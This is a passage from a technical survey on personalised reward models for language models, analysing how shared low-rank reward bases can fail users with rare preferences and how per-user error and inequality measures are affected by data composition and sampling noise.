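Every majority user then gets their favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item that they rate at zero. The proof relies on the groups sharing no items, which makes the singular values of the whole table those of the two groups put together. The cut-off falls between the two groups' values, so the approximation reproduces the majority's ratings exactly and sets the minority's to zero. This leaves all items tied for a minority user, and the system breaks ties by popularity.

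In the running example, the singular values are √45, √45 and √10, or about 6.7, 6.7 and 3.2. Any tolerance between 3.2 and 6.7 produces the two-function basis that leaves out worked examples.

The assumption about singular values is demanding because it requires the majority's least common taste to be more common than the minority's most common one. If the ninety majority users split 45, 40 and 5, their smallest singular value is √5, or about 2.2. A system that keeps all the majority's tastes must then also keep the minority's, and a system with a tolerance of 3 would drop the five majority users and keep the ten minority users. The theorem also assumes that the tolerance falls in the gap, and whether a real developer's tolerance does so is an empirical question.

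Fedorova and colleagues prove a similar result for groups whose tastes overlap, but only for a very lopsided population. One of the result's conditions implies that there must be at least about 5.7·n^1.5·κ users, where n is the number of items and κ is the highest total rating of any unpopular item. With 100 items and an unpopular item that ten people fully like, this means more than 56,000 users.

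Part of the theorem carries over to reward models. The discarding step requires only that the minority's reward arrows are at right angles to the majority's, as in the running example. It doesn't require separate items, so it also applies to a truncated decomposition of users' reward differences, and roughly to the table of picks from which PReF starts. The tie-breaking has a counterpart too. When a user's weights are all zero, the system has no basis for choosing between responses, so the user probably gets the language model's default, which its developer has usually tuned to average taste.

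The theorem doesn't cover PReF after its starting point, when the fit switches to the logistic loss and to functions that take text as input. It also doesn't cover LoRe, whose simplex constraint rules out setting all of a user's weights to zero. Real preferences also overlap, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, so a reward model is unlikely to fail a minority user on every pair. The theorem is best read as showing that a basis can fit the majority very well without fitting a minority at all.

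The same tendency can appear without any explicit limit on rank. Fedorova and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to choose two of four books for Goodreads readers. It got at least one right for 98.8% of 21,310 test users, compared with 83% expected from guessing. They then looked at readers who had shelved a book by one of ten little-known authors, with popular authors as the alternatives. The model recommended the little-known author's book between 7% and 58% of the time, depending on the author, where guessing would give 50%. They had selected these authors because the model rarely recommended them correctly, and each had only 10 to 26 test readers, so we can't infer from these figures how common the problem is.

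### Penalties on unusual weights

Developers penalise large weights so that the model doesn't fit noise. The penalty pulls each user's weights towards a particular value, which in PReF is zero, where all responses get the same reward. This mostly makes predictions less confident, and shrinking all of a user's weights by the same factor doesn't change how responses rank. The penalty does more harm to a user whose preference depends on a reward function that gives responses similar scores, because that user needs a large weight to express that preference.

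Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, and penalise both. A strong penalty on deviations pulls users towards the population direction. For a user who wants the opposite of what most people want, this is worse than a pull towards zero, because the model ranks pairs the wrong way round instead of being unsure. Because the fit is weighted by comparison, the penalty is also stronger, relative to a user's own data, for users with fewer comparisons. Someone with a quarter of the average number faces four times the relative penalty of a user with the average number.

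Eldagla and colleagues chose the penalties by accuracy on held-out data. The penalty they chose for deviations was a thousand times the penalty for the population term. Accuracy differed by only about 0.001 between the settings they compared. A change of ten percentage points for 1% of users would shift average accuracy by the same amount, so this procedure can hardly detect how a penalty affects a small minority.

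The penalty does not seem to have been the main obstacle in this case. Eldagla and colleagues set the penalty on deviations to values from 0 to 16, and the personal terms brought no measurable gain in average accuracy at any setting, even with no penalty. Weak regularisation can also let a basis memorise its training comparisons, which makes it of little use to anyone, including minority users. On Community Alignment, LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training comparisons but only 61% on new ones, while the penalised model reached 72.5% and 67% respectively. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to regularisation.

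LoRe's released code has a different kind of optional penalty, which pulls the basis functions towards the pretrained model's single reward. Eldagla and colleagues switched it off because that setting was the most favourable to LoRe. With the penalty on, a preference has to outweigh the pull towards this general-purpose reward, as well as other users' preferences, to influence the basis.

### Frozen embeddings

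Common preferences may gain some of their advantage before anyone fits a basis. The frozen network behind LoRe and the model of Eldagla and colleagues is an ordinary reward model, trained to give one reward for everyone. In such training, opposing choices largely cancel out, so features on which people disagree may be weak or missing, as Barreto and colleagues found when they reused features learned without user identifiers.

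Eldagla and colleagues located eleven concepts in a frozen network's embeddings, but these amounted to only about 3.5 independent directions. Five concepts related to quality amounted to about 1.5, and the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98. A linear basis built on these embeddings could not easily represent a user who wants one of those two without the other. However, the overlap may come partly from the contrasting texts used to define the concepts, because the language model that wrote them may have changed several qualities at once.

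The embeddings also contain more information than the pretrained reward uses. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues fitted a population direction that predicted 70.5% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.05. Their simulated users can't be used to find what the embeddings lack, because the researchers defined each simulated reward as a direction within the embeddings.

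Bose and colleagues describe two ways to make the basis more flexible. Training a small neural network on top of the frozen embeddings allows more complicated functions of those embeddings. Fine-tuning the earlier layers can add features that the embeddings lack, though the same summed loss determines which features the network learns.

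## How does the make-up of the training data decide who is covered?

The entry thresholds above depend on how many users share a preference, but the fit includes data only from users who annotated. A rare preference may fail to enter the basis because too few of its holders annotated, because each of them made too few comparisons, or because the response pairs did not differ on what they care about.

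### Pairs that hide a preference

When two responses are equally good by a user's standard, the user's pick contains no information about that standard. In the example with 45, 45 and 10 users, suppose that every pair differs on the two majority features, but only a share d of the pairs differ on worked examples. Covering worked examples can lower the loss only on that share, so with equally strong preferences the minority needs to make up

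q > 1/(1 + 2d)

of all users to get one of the two functions. This is the same threshold as for minority users who supply fewer comparisons than others, with d in place of c.

Response pairs written by language models often lack the necessary variation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone struggling with a loss. In every country, substantial numbers preferred traditional answers and substantial numbers preferred secular ones. Participants were similarly divided between answers that stress security ("survival" values) and answers that stress self-expression. But 21 language models, answering the same prompts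 in English, gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

Developers usually collect candidate responses by sampling a model several times independently. On average, a set of four such responses included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither value. If the figures for traditional responses applied directly to d in the formula above, the threshold would fall from 77% of users to 45%.

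Zhang and colleagues also tested what models can learn from such data. They built versions of PRISM with different candidate responses and had a GPT-4o judge pick the response in each pair that was closer to one chosen value, so all the picks in a run reflected the same preference. Language models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses beat the original model at expressing that value only about as often as chance, while those fine-tuned on the jointly written responses won about 70–90% of the time. A preference can therefore be hard to learn even when every annotator holds it. However, the experiment tuned language models directly and did not fit a shared reward basis. The judge also disagreed with hand labels on 14% of test pairs for one value dimension and 22% for the other.

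Asking for answers that reflect diverse values may do little for preferences that are not about values. For example, four answers may differ in religious outlook but all be written as ordinary paragraphs, so a user who prefers dialogues could not show that preference by choosing among them.

### More raters or more comparisons from each?

Given suitable pairs, a developer with a fixed budget must decide how many people to ask. The bound by Barreto and colleagues mentioned earlier, on the gap between a model's average loss on the training picks and over the whole population, helps with this choice. If m raters supply n comparisons each, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

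gap ≤ (1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ)

W measures how much the loss varies across one rater's choices, and B measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Adding raters shrinks the whole bound, while adding comparisons per rater shrinks only the W term.

The bound assumes that the developer draws raters at random from the population the model will serve, and draws each rater's comparisons independently. It applies to a loss that is capped and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and to a model chosen before the developer sees the data. For a fitted model, Barreto and colleagues prove a similar bound that grows with the logarithm of a measure of how many different models the fitting could have produced.

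Suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 5%. The bound then gives these figures:

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 60 | unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

With 60 raters, increasing the number of comparisons each one makes from 100 to an unlimited number barely lowers the bound. Spreading the same 6,000 comparisons over 600 raters cuts the bound to a quarter of its value. For any fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each rater makes only one.

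That extreme would be useless for fitting a basis. With unrestricted weights, a developer can fit a single pick by putting a positive or negative weight on almost any function, so the pick does not favour one basis over another. In general, K weights can fit K picks perfectly under almost any basis, so a rater's picks start to constrain the functions only after roughly the K-th. Penalties and the simplex constraint restrict the weights, so earlier picks then carry some information. When Barreto and colleagues apply the bound to the full two-stage procedure, they count fitting a user's weights as part of the model, so each rater must also supply the comparisons for that fit.

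The bound is weak for minorities because it applies to an average. A group making up 1% of users could have any loss without pushing the average gap above 0.015. A developer can apply the same formula to the group alone, but then only the group's members count as raters. A pool of 600 raters would include about six of them, and with ten comparisons from each, the gap could be as large as 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. No realistic number of comparisons from those six people would lower that limit much.

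Real annotators may also differ from the users who come later. Barreto and colleagues simulated this with users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Each feature had a 65% chance of being liked by a new user, but a different chance of being liked by a rater. This mismatch lowered accuracy, though less for the personalised model than for a single reward shared by all users. Raters and new users differed only in how common each taste was. Both groups cared about the same 13 features, so the experiment did not include anyone whose taste was missing from the training data.

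### When do users' picks determine the basis?

A missing taste causes a problem that can be written in one line. Suppose there is a direction v for which w_u · v = 0 for every training user u. Take any function h of prompts and responses, and replace the basis φ with φ + h·v. Then

w_u · (φ + h·v) = w_u · φ + (w_u · v)·h = w_u · φ

Every training user's reward stays the same whatever h is, so even unlimited picks from these users cannot determine h. A later user with w · v = 1 gets the reward w · φ + h, which could be anything. For instance, if no training user cares about worked examples, a developer who adds a function for that preference has no data to fit it.

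*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a condition of this kind, called decision-relevant user diversity. The condition concerns changes to the basis functions that would make the system recommend noticeably worse responses while users' weights stay almost the same. It requires every such change to alter the existing users' rewards by some minimum amount on average. The condition holds if the users' weight vectors span all K dimensions, which means no direction v like the one above exists.

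The theorem concerns a system that repeatedly refits its model to all past picks and recommends responses accordingly. Its regret is the total reward that users lose because the system's top response is not their best one. With user diversity, Kang proves that this total stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Without diversity, the total grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for every method in a broad class. The theorem also needs the following assumptions:

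- Every user's true reward is a weighted sum of the same K functions.
- A fixed, finite set of users supplies the picks and receives the recommendations.
- The possible models form a closed and bounded set, and rewards vary continuously.
- For practically every prompt, each user's best response beats all others by some fixed minimum margin.

The claim that diversity is necessary is doubtful under these assumptions. If a change to the basis barely alters anyone's reward, it cannot alter anyone's best response, because the best response beats the others by a fixed margin. The case without diversity therefore appears never to arise. Kang's theorem for learning from stored data also supports this doubt, since its fast rate requires only the regularity assumptions, not diversity. Proving that diversity is necessary would probably require dropping the fixed-margin assumption.

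For users with rare preferences, the spanning condition is more useful than the regret theorem. The theorem covers only people who already supply picks, and it assumes that everyone's reward lies within the span. The spanning condition shows what the training users must have in common with a later user. But it is either met or not, and one training user in a thousand can be enough to meet it. The theorem's limit on total regret depends on how much a wrong basis would raise the average loss. If the error affects only a share q of users, the part of the limit that covers early learning grows roughly as 1/q², so it is about a hundred times larger for a group of 1% than for one of 10%.

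Kang's simulations used ten functions and between 10 and 100 users, and the results matched the theorem. Kang measured diversity by adding up the variation in users' weights over all directions that matter for hard choices. This sum can be large even when the weights don't vary in one of those directions, so it is a poor test of whether any user represents a rare taste.

### How many holders of a rare preference are in the data?

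Five datasets recur in this field. For each one, the table shows how many users it contains or how many the cited study used to fit its basis.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons from each | Users who hold a rare preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, as used for LoRe | 643 people | about 4 | 6 or 7, if 1% hold it |
| Reddit TLDR, as used for LoRe | 20 people | 100 or 150 | probably none, if 1% hold it |
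| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | median of 67 | about 36, if 1% hold it |
| Attributes, made for PReF | 84 simulated users | 100 | 12 for each trait |
| PersonalLLM, as used for LoRe | 1,000 simulated users | 45 | about 100 for each reward model |

The PRISM participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, mostly on prompts of their own, so they have few pairs in common. Bose and colleagues split the participants they kept into two equal groups and fitted the basis on half of each person's data in one group, an average of 3.84 comparisons per person. A preference held by 1% of that group would appear in about 25 comparisons, while each basis function has 4,096 numbers to fit. A developer could not expect to learn a new function from so few comparisons, even if the fit gave that 1% extra weight.

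Reddit TLDR, by contrast, has many labels from few people. Bose and colleagues kept 40 workers, who had labelled an average of 4,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries each. Twenty of these workers supplied the picks for the basis. If 5% of the population hold a preference, a random group of twenty people has a 64% chance of including at least one person who holds it, and the chance falls to 18% if only 1% do. More labels from the same twenty people would not raise these chances. Because the responses are all summaries, the picks also cannot reveal tastes in conversation or advice.

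Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues, contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 annotators, a separate group from the 15,000 people who took part in the survey. Most comparisons (66%) are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three jointly written responses and one default response, so the pairs vary more than in earlier datasets. Zhang and colleagues also provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 annotators in total. Balancing makes the annotators more representative in those respects, but preferences that are rare within every demographic group may still be underrepresented.

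### Simulated users that the basis can always fit

Attributes is the set of 84 simulated users used in PReF's study with volunteers. Shenfeld and colleagues used every possible combination of two traits from seven opposed pairs, so each trait, including a liking for rude or uncertain answers, has exactly 12 holders (14% of users) and none is rarer than another. For the same 100 prompts, all the users judged responses that a language model had written to display the traits. The data therefore meet all the requirements for learning these seven dimensions, and PReF's eight functions are enough to represent them if they combine additively.

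PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, scored by the ten reward models that Bose and colleagues blended to make LoRe's simulated users. They drew each user's weights at random, so user u's reward is

r_u = w_u1 R_1 + w_u2 R_2 + … + w_u10 R_10

where R_1 to R_10 are the ten reward models. If a developer sets the ten basis functions equal to R_1 to R_10, the user's own weights, which LoRe permits, reproduce this reward exactly. The approximation error of the best ten-function basis is therefore zero for every user that this recipe can produce, including users who were not in the training data.

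A fitted basis can still serve some of these users badly. The developer may choose fewer than ten functions, or the fit may neglect a reward model that few users follow. PersonalLLM can reveal such neglect within the span if few users follow some of the reward models, as in later unbalanced versions. In Bose and colleagues' "very diverse" setting, each user puts almost all their weight on one reward model, and each model gets about a tenth of the users. For every prompt, they also paired the user's highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one, so the pair nearly always showed the user's preference.

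The recipe cannot produce a user whose reward lies outside the span of the ten reward models. Barreto and colleagues came closer to testing such a user with a leave-one-out test, in which they treated nine of the reward models as the raters and the tenth as a new user, and repeated this for each of the ten. The held-out model's reward may lie outside the span of the other nine, but it is still unlikely to resemble an idiosyncratic person's reward, because each reward model reflects the pooled preferences of many people.

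### What filters remove

Before fitting, researchers often drop people with little data, because a study needs enough picks from each person to fit weights and test them. Bose and colleagues removed the roughly 14% of PRISM participants who had fewer than six dialogues, as well as TLDR workers with fewer than 50 annotations. But if people with unusual tastes tend to give up early, perhaps because none of the responses suit them, the filter removes them disproportionately. Suppose it drops half of a 10% minority and 10% of everyone else. It then removes 14% of users overall, and the minority's share falls to 5.8%.

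It is unknown whether unusual users are less active in these datasets, and they may be more active. Either way, the filter removes people from the test data as well as the training data, so the reported accuracy cannot show how well the model would serve them. A developer who needs long records for testing could still use the short ones for training, although a person with three picks would add little to the basis.

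Filters on pairs can remove rare preferences more directly. The ten PersonalLLM reward models agree on many pairs. Barreto and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they dropped every pair on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. If one model has a preference that no other shares, this filter deletes much of the evidence for it. When Shenfeld and colleagues prepared PRISM for PReF, they kept 2,262 prompts that they considered controversial. Such a filter is likely to keep a question that divides the public evenly, but it may drop one on which only 1% of people want something different.

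### What annotations by language models leave out

Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to stand in for the PRISM participants. They gave it a profile of each person's age, religion, values, uses of AI and ratings of qualities such as creativity, and it produced about 110,000 choices between responses. Asking for each judgement with the responses in both orders reduces the effect of a response's position.

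A preference missing from the profile can affect these picks only if the model infers it from the rest of the profile. The model may instead fill in preferences it associates with people of that age or religion, which makes users with the same profile seem more alike than they are. Bose and colleagues warn that language-model evaluators favour dominant preferences and undervalue minority ones. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work that found a high correlation between this kind of simulated judgement and human preferences, but the overall correlation can be high even if the model imitates unusual people poorly.

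The simulated data also limit which responses users can choose between. For each prompt, a language model revised a baseline response to suit one randomly chosen participant, and the simulated users compared the two versions. If 1% of participants share a preference, about 23 of the 2,262 pairs contain a response written for one of them, and the other pairs reflect that preference only by chance.

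Simulation can also make a preference too common, as with the fondness for rudeness in Attributes. In both cases, the mix of preferences in the basis reflects the researchers' design and the language model's assumptions, so it doesn't show how many real people the basis would miss.

### Recruitment, oversampling and overlap

The most direct remedy is to recruit more people with the rare preference. To find 50 people with a preference that 1% of people hold, a developer who recruits at random needs about 5,000 annotators, more than Community Alignment has. Screening them first needs fewer comparisons than collecting full data from everyone. Ten comparisons from each of 5,000 people come to 50,000, about a fifth of the number in Community Alignment, and the developer can then collect more from the 50 who hold the preference. But the responses in the screening pairs must differ on that preference,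 so the developer has to know in advance what it is. Recruiting also doesn't help a user whose preference nobody else shares.

The evidence for recruiting more raters is indirect. Barreto and colleagues found that predictions for new users improved as they raised the number of simulated raters from 20 to 100. But they kept the number of comparisons per rater roughly constant, so the total amount of data also grew fivefold, and the experiment doesn't show that more raters help when the total amount of data is fixed. The results are also averaged over new users, so they don't show whether predictions improved for those with rare tastes.

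Oversampling the existing data is easier. A developer who repeats every comparison from a 10% minority five times exceeds the factor of 4.5 that the minority needed in the running example. In a fit that weights by comparison, this has the same effect as weighting those comparisons more heavily in the loss. However, a minority with six annotators still has only six after oversampling, and the copies repeat their mistakes as well as their preferences. Oversampling can help when the data already determine what the minority wants and the rest of the population outweighs it, but it cannot help with the 25 PRISM comparisons.

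Both remedies require the developer to find the minority. Overlapping annotation, in which many people judge the same pairs, helps by showing who regularly disagrees with the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues call a large dataset of this kind an important goal, since PReF needs the overlap for its starting point. Community Alignment now has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. LoRe doesn't need overlap, because its functions can score any text. On a fixed budget, more annotators per prompt also means fewer prompts.

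A developer can learn little about who holds a rare preference from a single shared prompt. Ten annotators include a holder of a 1% preference only about 10% of the time, and if ordinary users disagree with the majority on a fifth of pairs, about two of the ten will disagree anyway. Repeated disagreement is more informative. Suppose each of 3,603 annotators judges 20 shared pairs, and holders of the rare preference disagree with the majority half the time. A developer who flags everyone with ten or more disagreements would find about 21 of the 36 holders, along with about nine ordinary users. But an annotator who clicks at random also disagrees half the time. To tell holders from random clickers, the developer has to check whether a reward fitted to some of a flagged person's choices predicts the others, which again takes many comparisons from that person.

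## How can the error of each user be measured and compared?

To compare users fairly, we have to subtract the error that no model could remove. No model could predict an erratic user's picks well, so a low accuracy score doesn't by itself show that the basis fails that user.

### Error above the user's own best

In the notation from earlier, the approximation error of user u is

A_u = L_u(r_perm) − L_u(r_any)

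This is the user's loss under the best permitted weights minus the loss of the best private model, fitted to that user alone.

Raw accuracy can be lower for a user whom the basis fits better. Suppose a model predicts 73% of an erratic user's choices and 80% of a consistent user's. If the best possible models would predict 73% and 95%, using the basis loses no accuracy for the erratic user and 15 percentage points for the consistent user.

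*The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of subtraction for principal component analysis, which compresses data into a few shared dimensions. In its example, one group fits perfectly into one dimension and another fits equally badly into any. A developer who minimises the larger raw error will focus only on the second group, whose error cannot fall, and may let the first group's error rise without helping the second. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (Xu, Yang and Wood, 2026) calls the difference between a group's error and the lowest it could achieve "reconstruction regret", and notes that groups with equal raw errors may still have unequal regret.

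Both papers compare a group with its own best subspace of the same rank. For reward models, this can hide individual errors. For example, ten users might each have a taste unrelated to anyone else's. A two-function basis fitted to the majority would miss all ten users' rewards completely, but one fitted to these ten alone would still miss eight. The group's regret is the difference, which is only a fifth of its total reward. Measuring each user against a private model avoids this problem.

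### What stands in for the best possible model

With simulated users, researchers can compute L_u(r_any) because they wrote the rewards themselves. In one test by Eldagla and colleagues, the true rewards predicted every held-out pick, while reward directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. Even with an average of 240 picks per user, treating the fitted direction as the best possible model would understate the approximation error by nine points.

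For real people, analysts have three substitutes. The most common is to leave the term out and report held-out accuracy, which in effect assumes that all users are equally predictable.

Another option is to fit a separate model to each user who has supplied enough data, but few users have. Shenfeld and colleagues needed more than 500 comparisons per simulated user, and only 37 of the 200 Community Alignment participants that Eldagla and colleagues selected had at least 250. A separate model fitted to fewer comparisons often does worse than the shared basis, which makes the estimated approximation error negative. The true error cannot be negative, so this result means only that the separate model had too little data.

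The third substitute is the user's own consistency, measured by asking the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether chatbot users like answers that draw on stored facts about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

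Repeat agreement puts limits on how accurate any model can be. If a user picks the better response with the same probability p on every pair, the agreement a between two sessions is

a = p² + (1 − p)², so p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

An agreement of 68% then gives p = 80%, which is also the best accuracy a model could reach. If the user is instead certain about some pairs and guesses on the rest, the best possible accuracy equals a, or 68%. Other patterns give values between these two. A model that scores 68% for such a user might therefore have reached the best possible accuracy or be twelve points below it. The 68% agreement is also uncertain by about eleven points either way, and by more if the ten participants differed much in consistency.

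A related approach scores the model against what the user would say on a typical day. *Disagreement deconvolution*, a method by Gordon and colleagues that *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) summarises, compares predictions with each annotator's stable opinion instead of a single answer. If a user's slips are unrelated to the model's mistakes and equally likely on all pairs, the accuracy q on stable opinions follows from the raw accuracy s:

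q = (s − (1 − p))/(2p − 1)

For a user with p = 80%, a raw score of 65% means the model gets 75% of stable opinions right. For a user with p = 70%, the same raw score means it gets 87.5% right. The division also magnifies chance errors, by a factor of 1.7 for p = 80% and 2.5 for p = 70%.

An analyst must also estimate the other term, L_u(r_perm), and can do so by fitting the weights to increasing numbers of answers and taking the level at which held-out accuracy stops rising. Eldagla and colleagues ran this test with 5 to 50 answers per new user.

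### Support rate and who counts as a minority

An analyst also needs to know whether the badly served users are the ones with rare preferences. Zhao and colleagues compute the support rate as

Supp(u) = [1/(N_u · (n − 1))] · Σ_i Σ_(v≠u) A_v(i)

N_u is the number of user u's pairs and n is the number of users. A_v(i) is 1 if user v scores the response u chose in pair i higher than the one u rejected, and 0 otherwise.

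The formula requires every other user's opinion on each of u's pairs. Zhao and colleagues could compute these opinions because their users were simulated. With real annotators, an analyst has to either average only over people who judged the same pairs or fill the gaps with a fitted model's predictions. Almost no annotators in PRISM judged the same pairs, and the predictions are least reliable for users with minority or unusual preferences.

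The running example of a hundred users shows how support rate relates to the basis. The table adds three new users. In the table, the basis covers brevity and formality, and weights can be positive or negative.

| User | Support rate | Share of reward that the basis misses |
|---|---|---|
| Likes brevity, or likes formality (90 users) | 72% | 0% |
| Likes worked examples (10 users) | 55% | 100% |
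| Newcomer who likes long answers | 28% | 0% |
| Newcomer who likes dialogues | 50% | 100% |
| Newcomer who clicks at random | 50% | no reward to miss |

The newcomer who likes long answers has by far the lowest support rate, yet a negative weight on brevity fits this person perfectly. Support rate measures how much other people agree with someone, whereas the span depends on whether other people care about the same features, even if they want the opposite. The newcomer who likes dialogues and the one who clicks at random have the same support rate, but a better basis could serve only the one who likes dialogues.

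Grouping users by demographics may not separate them by preference. If the ten users who like worked examples are spread evenly over five age groups of twenty people, the model's accuracy is 95% in every age group.

The cutoff for counting users as a minority also matters. Zhao and colleagues call the 15% of users with the lowest support rates the minority in their PersonalLLM data. Such a cutoff always produces a minority, even among people who want almost the same thing. In their other dataset, DSP, each simulated user likes one of five response styles, and the support rate is the share of users who like that style (5%, 25% or 60%). A lone user with an unrelated taste scores close to zero in DSP but 50% in PersonalLLM, so results that depend on the size of the support rate can't be compared between the two datasets.

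### What the summary measures miss

Papers usually condense the accuracies of all users into a few numbers. Zhao and colleagues report the mean accuracy of the minority and three measures of inequality. With a_u for the accuracy of user u, μ for the mean over users and σ for the standard deviation, these are

- the coefficient of variation, σ/μ
- the Gini coefficient, Σ_u Σ_v |a_u − a_v| / (2n²μ)
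- the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy against support rate, Σ_u (Supp(u) − mean support)(a_u − μ) / Σ_u (Supp(u) − mean support)²

All three are zero when the model predicts every user equally well. A slope of 0.5 means that a user whose support rate is ten percentage points lower has accuracy about five points lower.

The next table compares three models for the hundred users in the running example. Model A covers brevity and formality. Model B is a version of Model A that makes more mistakes for the majority. Model C spreads the loss evenly over all users.

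| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Minority accuracy, also the lowest user's | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Mean accuracy | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Slope on support rate | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0 |

Replacing model A with model B would improve all three inequality measures by about a quarter or more, but it would leave ninety users worse off and nobody better off. Zhao and colleagues warn of this and say that accuracy and inequality have to be read together. A table should at least give accuracy separately for the majority and the minority, because any change in the inequality measures could come from either group.

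The lowest accuracy of any user doesn't rise when accuracy for the majority falls, but it reflects only one person, so it wouldn't change if nine of the ten minority users were served well. The minority's mean accuracy includes all ten users, but a mean of 75% could come from ten users at 75% or from five at 100% and five at 50%.

The coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient don't depend on which users are badly served, so they would be the same if the ten low scores belonged to people with ordinary tastes. The coefficient of variation is also more sensitive to extreme cases. If fifty users lost ten points each instead of ten users losing fifty, the mean would still be 95%, but the coefficient of variation would fall by two thirds and the Gini coefficient by less than half.

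The slope accounts for rarity, but only as a linear trend. Users with very low support and a perfect fit, such as the newcomer who wants long answers, can flatten the line and hide the poor fit of users with support rates around 50%.

### How much of the spread is chance

All of these measures treat each user's accuracy as known. In PRISM, as Eldagla and colleagues used it, 1,029 people have 15,754 held-out pairs between them, with a median of 15 per person and a range from 8 to 32. A user with 15 pairs and a true accuracy of 65% has a standard error of

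√(0.65 × 0.35/15) = 0.123

or about 12 points. Now suppose that all 1,029 users have 15 pairs each and exactly the same true accuracy of 65%. The lowest score would most likely be 4 out of 15, or 27%. A paper that reported the worst-off user would describe a gap of 38 points among people whom the model serves equally well. The coefficient of variation would be 0.19 and the Gini coefficient about 0.11, though both should be zero.

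Chance plays a smaller but not negligible part in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who tested each of 100 simulated PersonalLLM users on 20 pairs. The lowest coefficient of variation they report is 0.133, for a model with an average accuracy of 89%. Sampling alone could produce a coefficient of about 0.08.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common measures of differences between groups are all too high on average for this reason. For the variance, they give the size of the excess:

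expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the bias, for users as well as for groups. If accuracies measured on 15 pairs per user have a standard deviation of 14 points around a mean of 65%, the corrected variance is 0.0196 − 0.0152 = 0.0044, so users' true accuracies have a standard deviation of only about 7 points. With so few pairs, the analyst should estimate each user's squared standard error as a_u(1 − a_u)/(N_u − 1), where N_u is the number of held-out pairs. Dividing by N_u instead makes the estimate 7% too small on average.

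Analysts often use the bootstrap to calculate an uncertainty interval for the corrected variance. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed data and repeats the calculation on each. These samples contain both the original chance variation and the variation from redrawing, so the correction needs to subtract both. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with 50 observations each and identical true accuracy. Across 1,000 repetitions, 99.7% of the 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero when they subtracted both kinds of variation, compared with none when they subtracted only the original.

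Correcting the variance doesn't identify which users are badly served, and intervals for single users don't do so reliably. The exact 95% interval for a score of 4 out of 15 runs from 8% to 55%, which excludes 65%. But about 13 of the 1,029 identical users would also have intervals entirely below 65% by chance.

Grouping users works better, provided the analyst forms the groups without looking at the test scores. A minority of 15% of PRISM users would have about 2,300 held-out pairs, which reduces the standard error of the group's accuracy to one percentage point. However, the group's accuracy doesn't show differences among its members, and idiosyncratic users can't be grouped.

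Shrinkage keeps individual estimates but pulls each one towards the mean. Each estimate keeps a fraction of its distance from the mean equal to the true variance divided by the observed variance, here 0.0044/0.0196, or about 23%. A user who scored 27% would get an estimate of about 56%. These estimates have smaller errors on average, but shrinkage also makes a truly exceptional user look nearly ordinary, so it is a poor way to find such users.

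A simple check on any search for low-scoring users is to split each user's held-out pairs in half. The analyst selects the lowest-scoring users on one half and scores them again on the other. If all users were identical, the selected users would average 65% on the second half. With a true standard deviation of 7 points and 15 pairs per user, the correlation between the two half-scores is only about 0.13, so most of the selected users would turn out to have been unlucky. No statistical method makes up for having so few pairs. Reducing one user's standard error to five points takes about 90 pairs.

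### Telling noise from an unusual preference

Even with plenty of pairs, accuracy alone can't tell an unusual preference from random clicking.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives an identity that separates lasting disagreement from guessing. For a given question, let D_diff be the chance that two different annotators disagree, and D_same the chance that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. Then

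D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where τ is the variance between annotators in their average answer, with answers coded as +1 and −1. If half the annotators always pick one response and half the other, D_diff is 50% and D_same is 0, so τ is 1. If everyone guesses, both are 50% and τ is 0. Without repeated questions, an analyst sees only D_diff, which is the same in both cases.

Careless answers can also create a false link between rarity and poor accuracy. Suppose that all users share one reward and each independently picks the better response 65% of the time. A user who by chance picks the worse response more often will agree less with the others, and a model that predicts the shared preference will score lower on that user's picks. If an analyst computes support rate and accuracy from the same picks, the slope of accuracy against support rate will be about 3.3, steeper than for model A above, even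 though no user has a rare preference. Computing support rate from one half of each user's picks and accuracy from the other half removes this effect.

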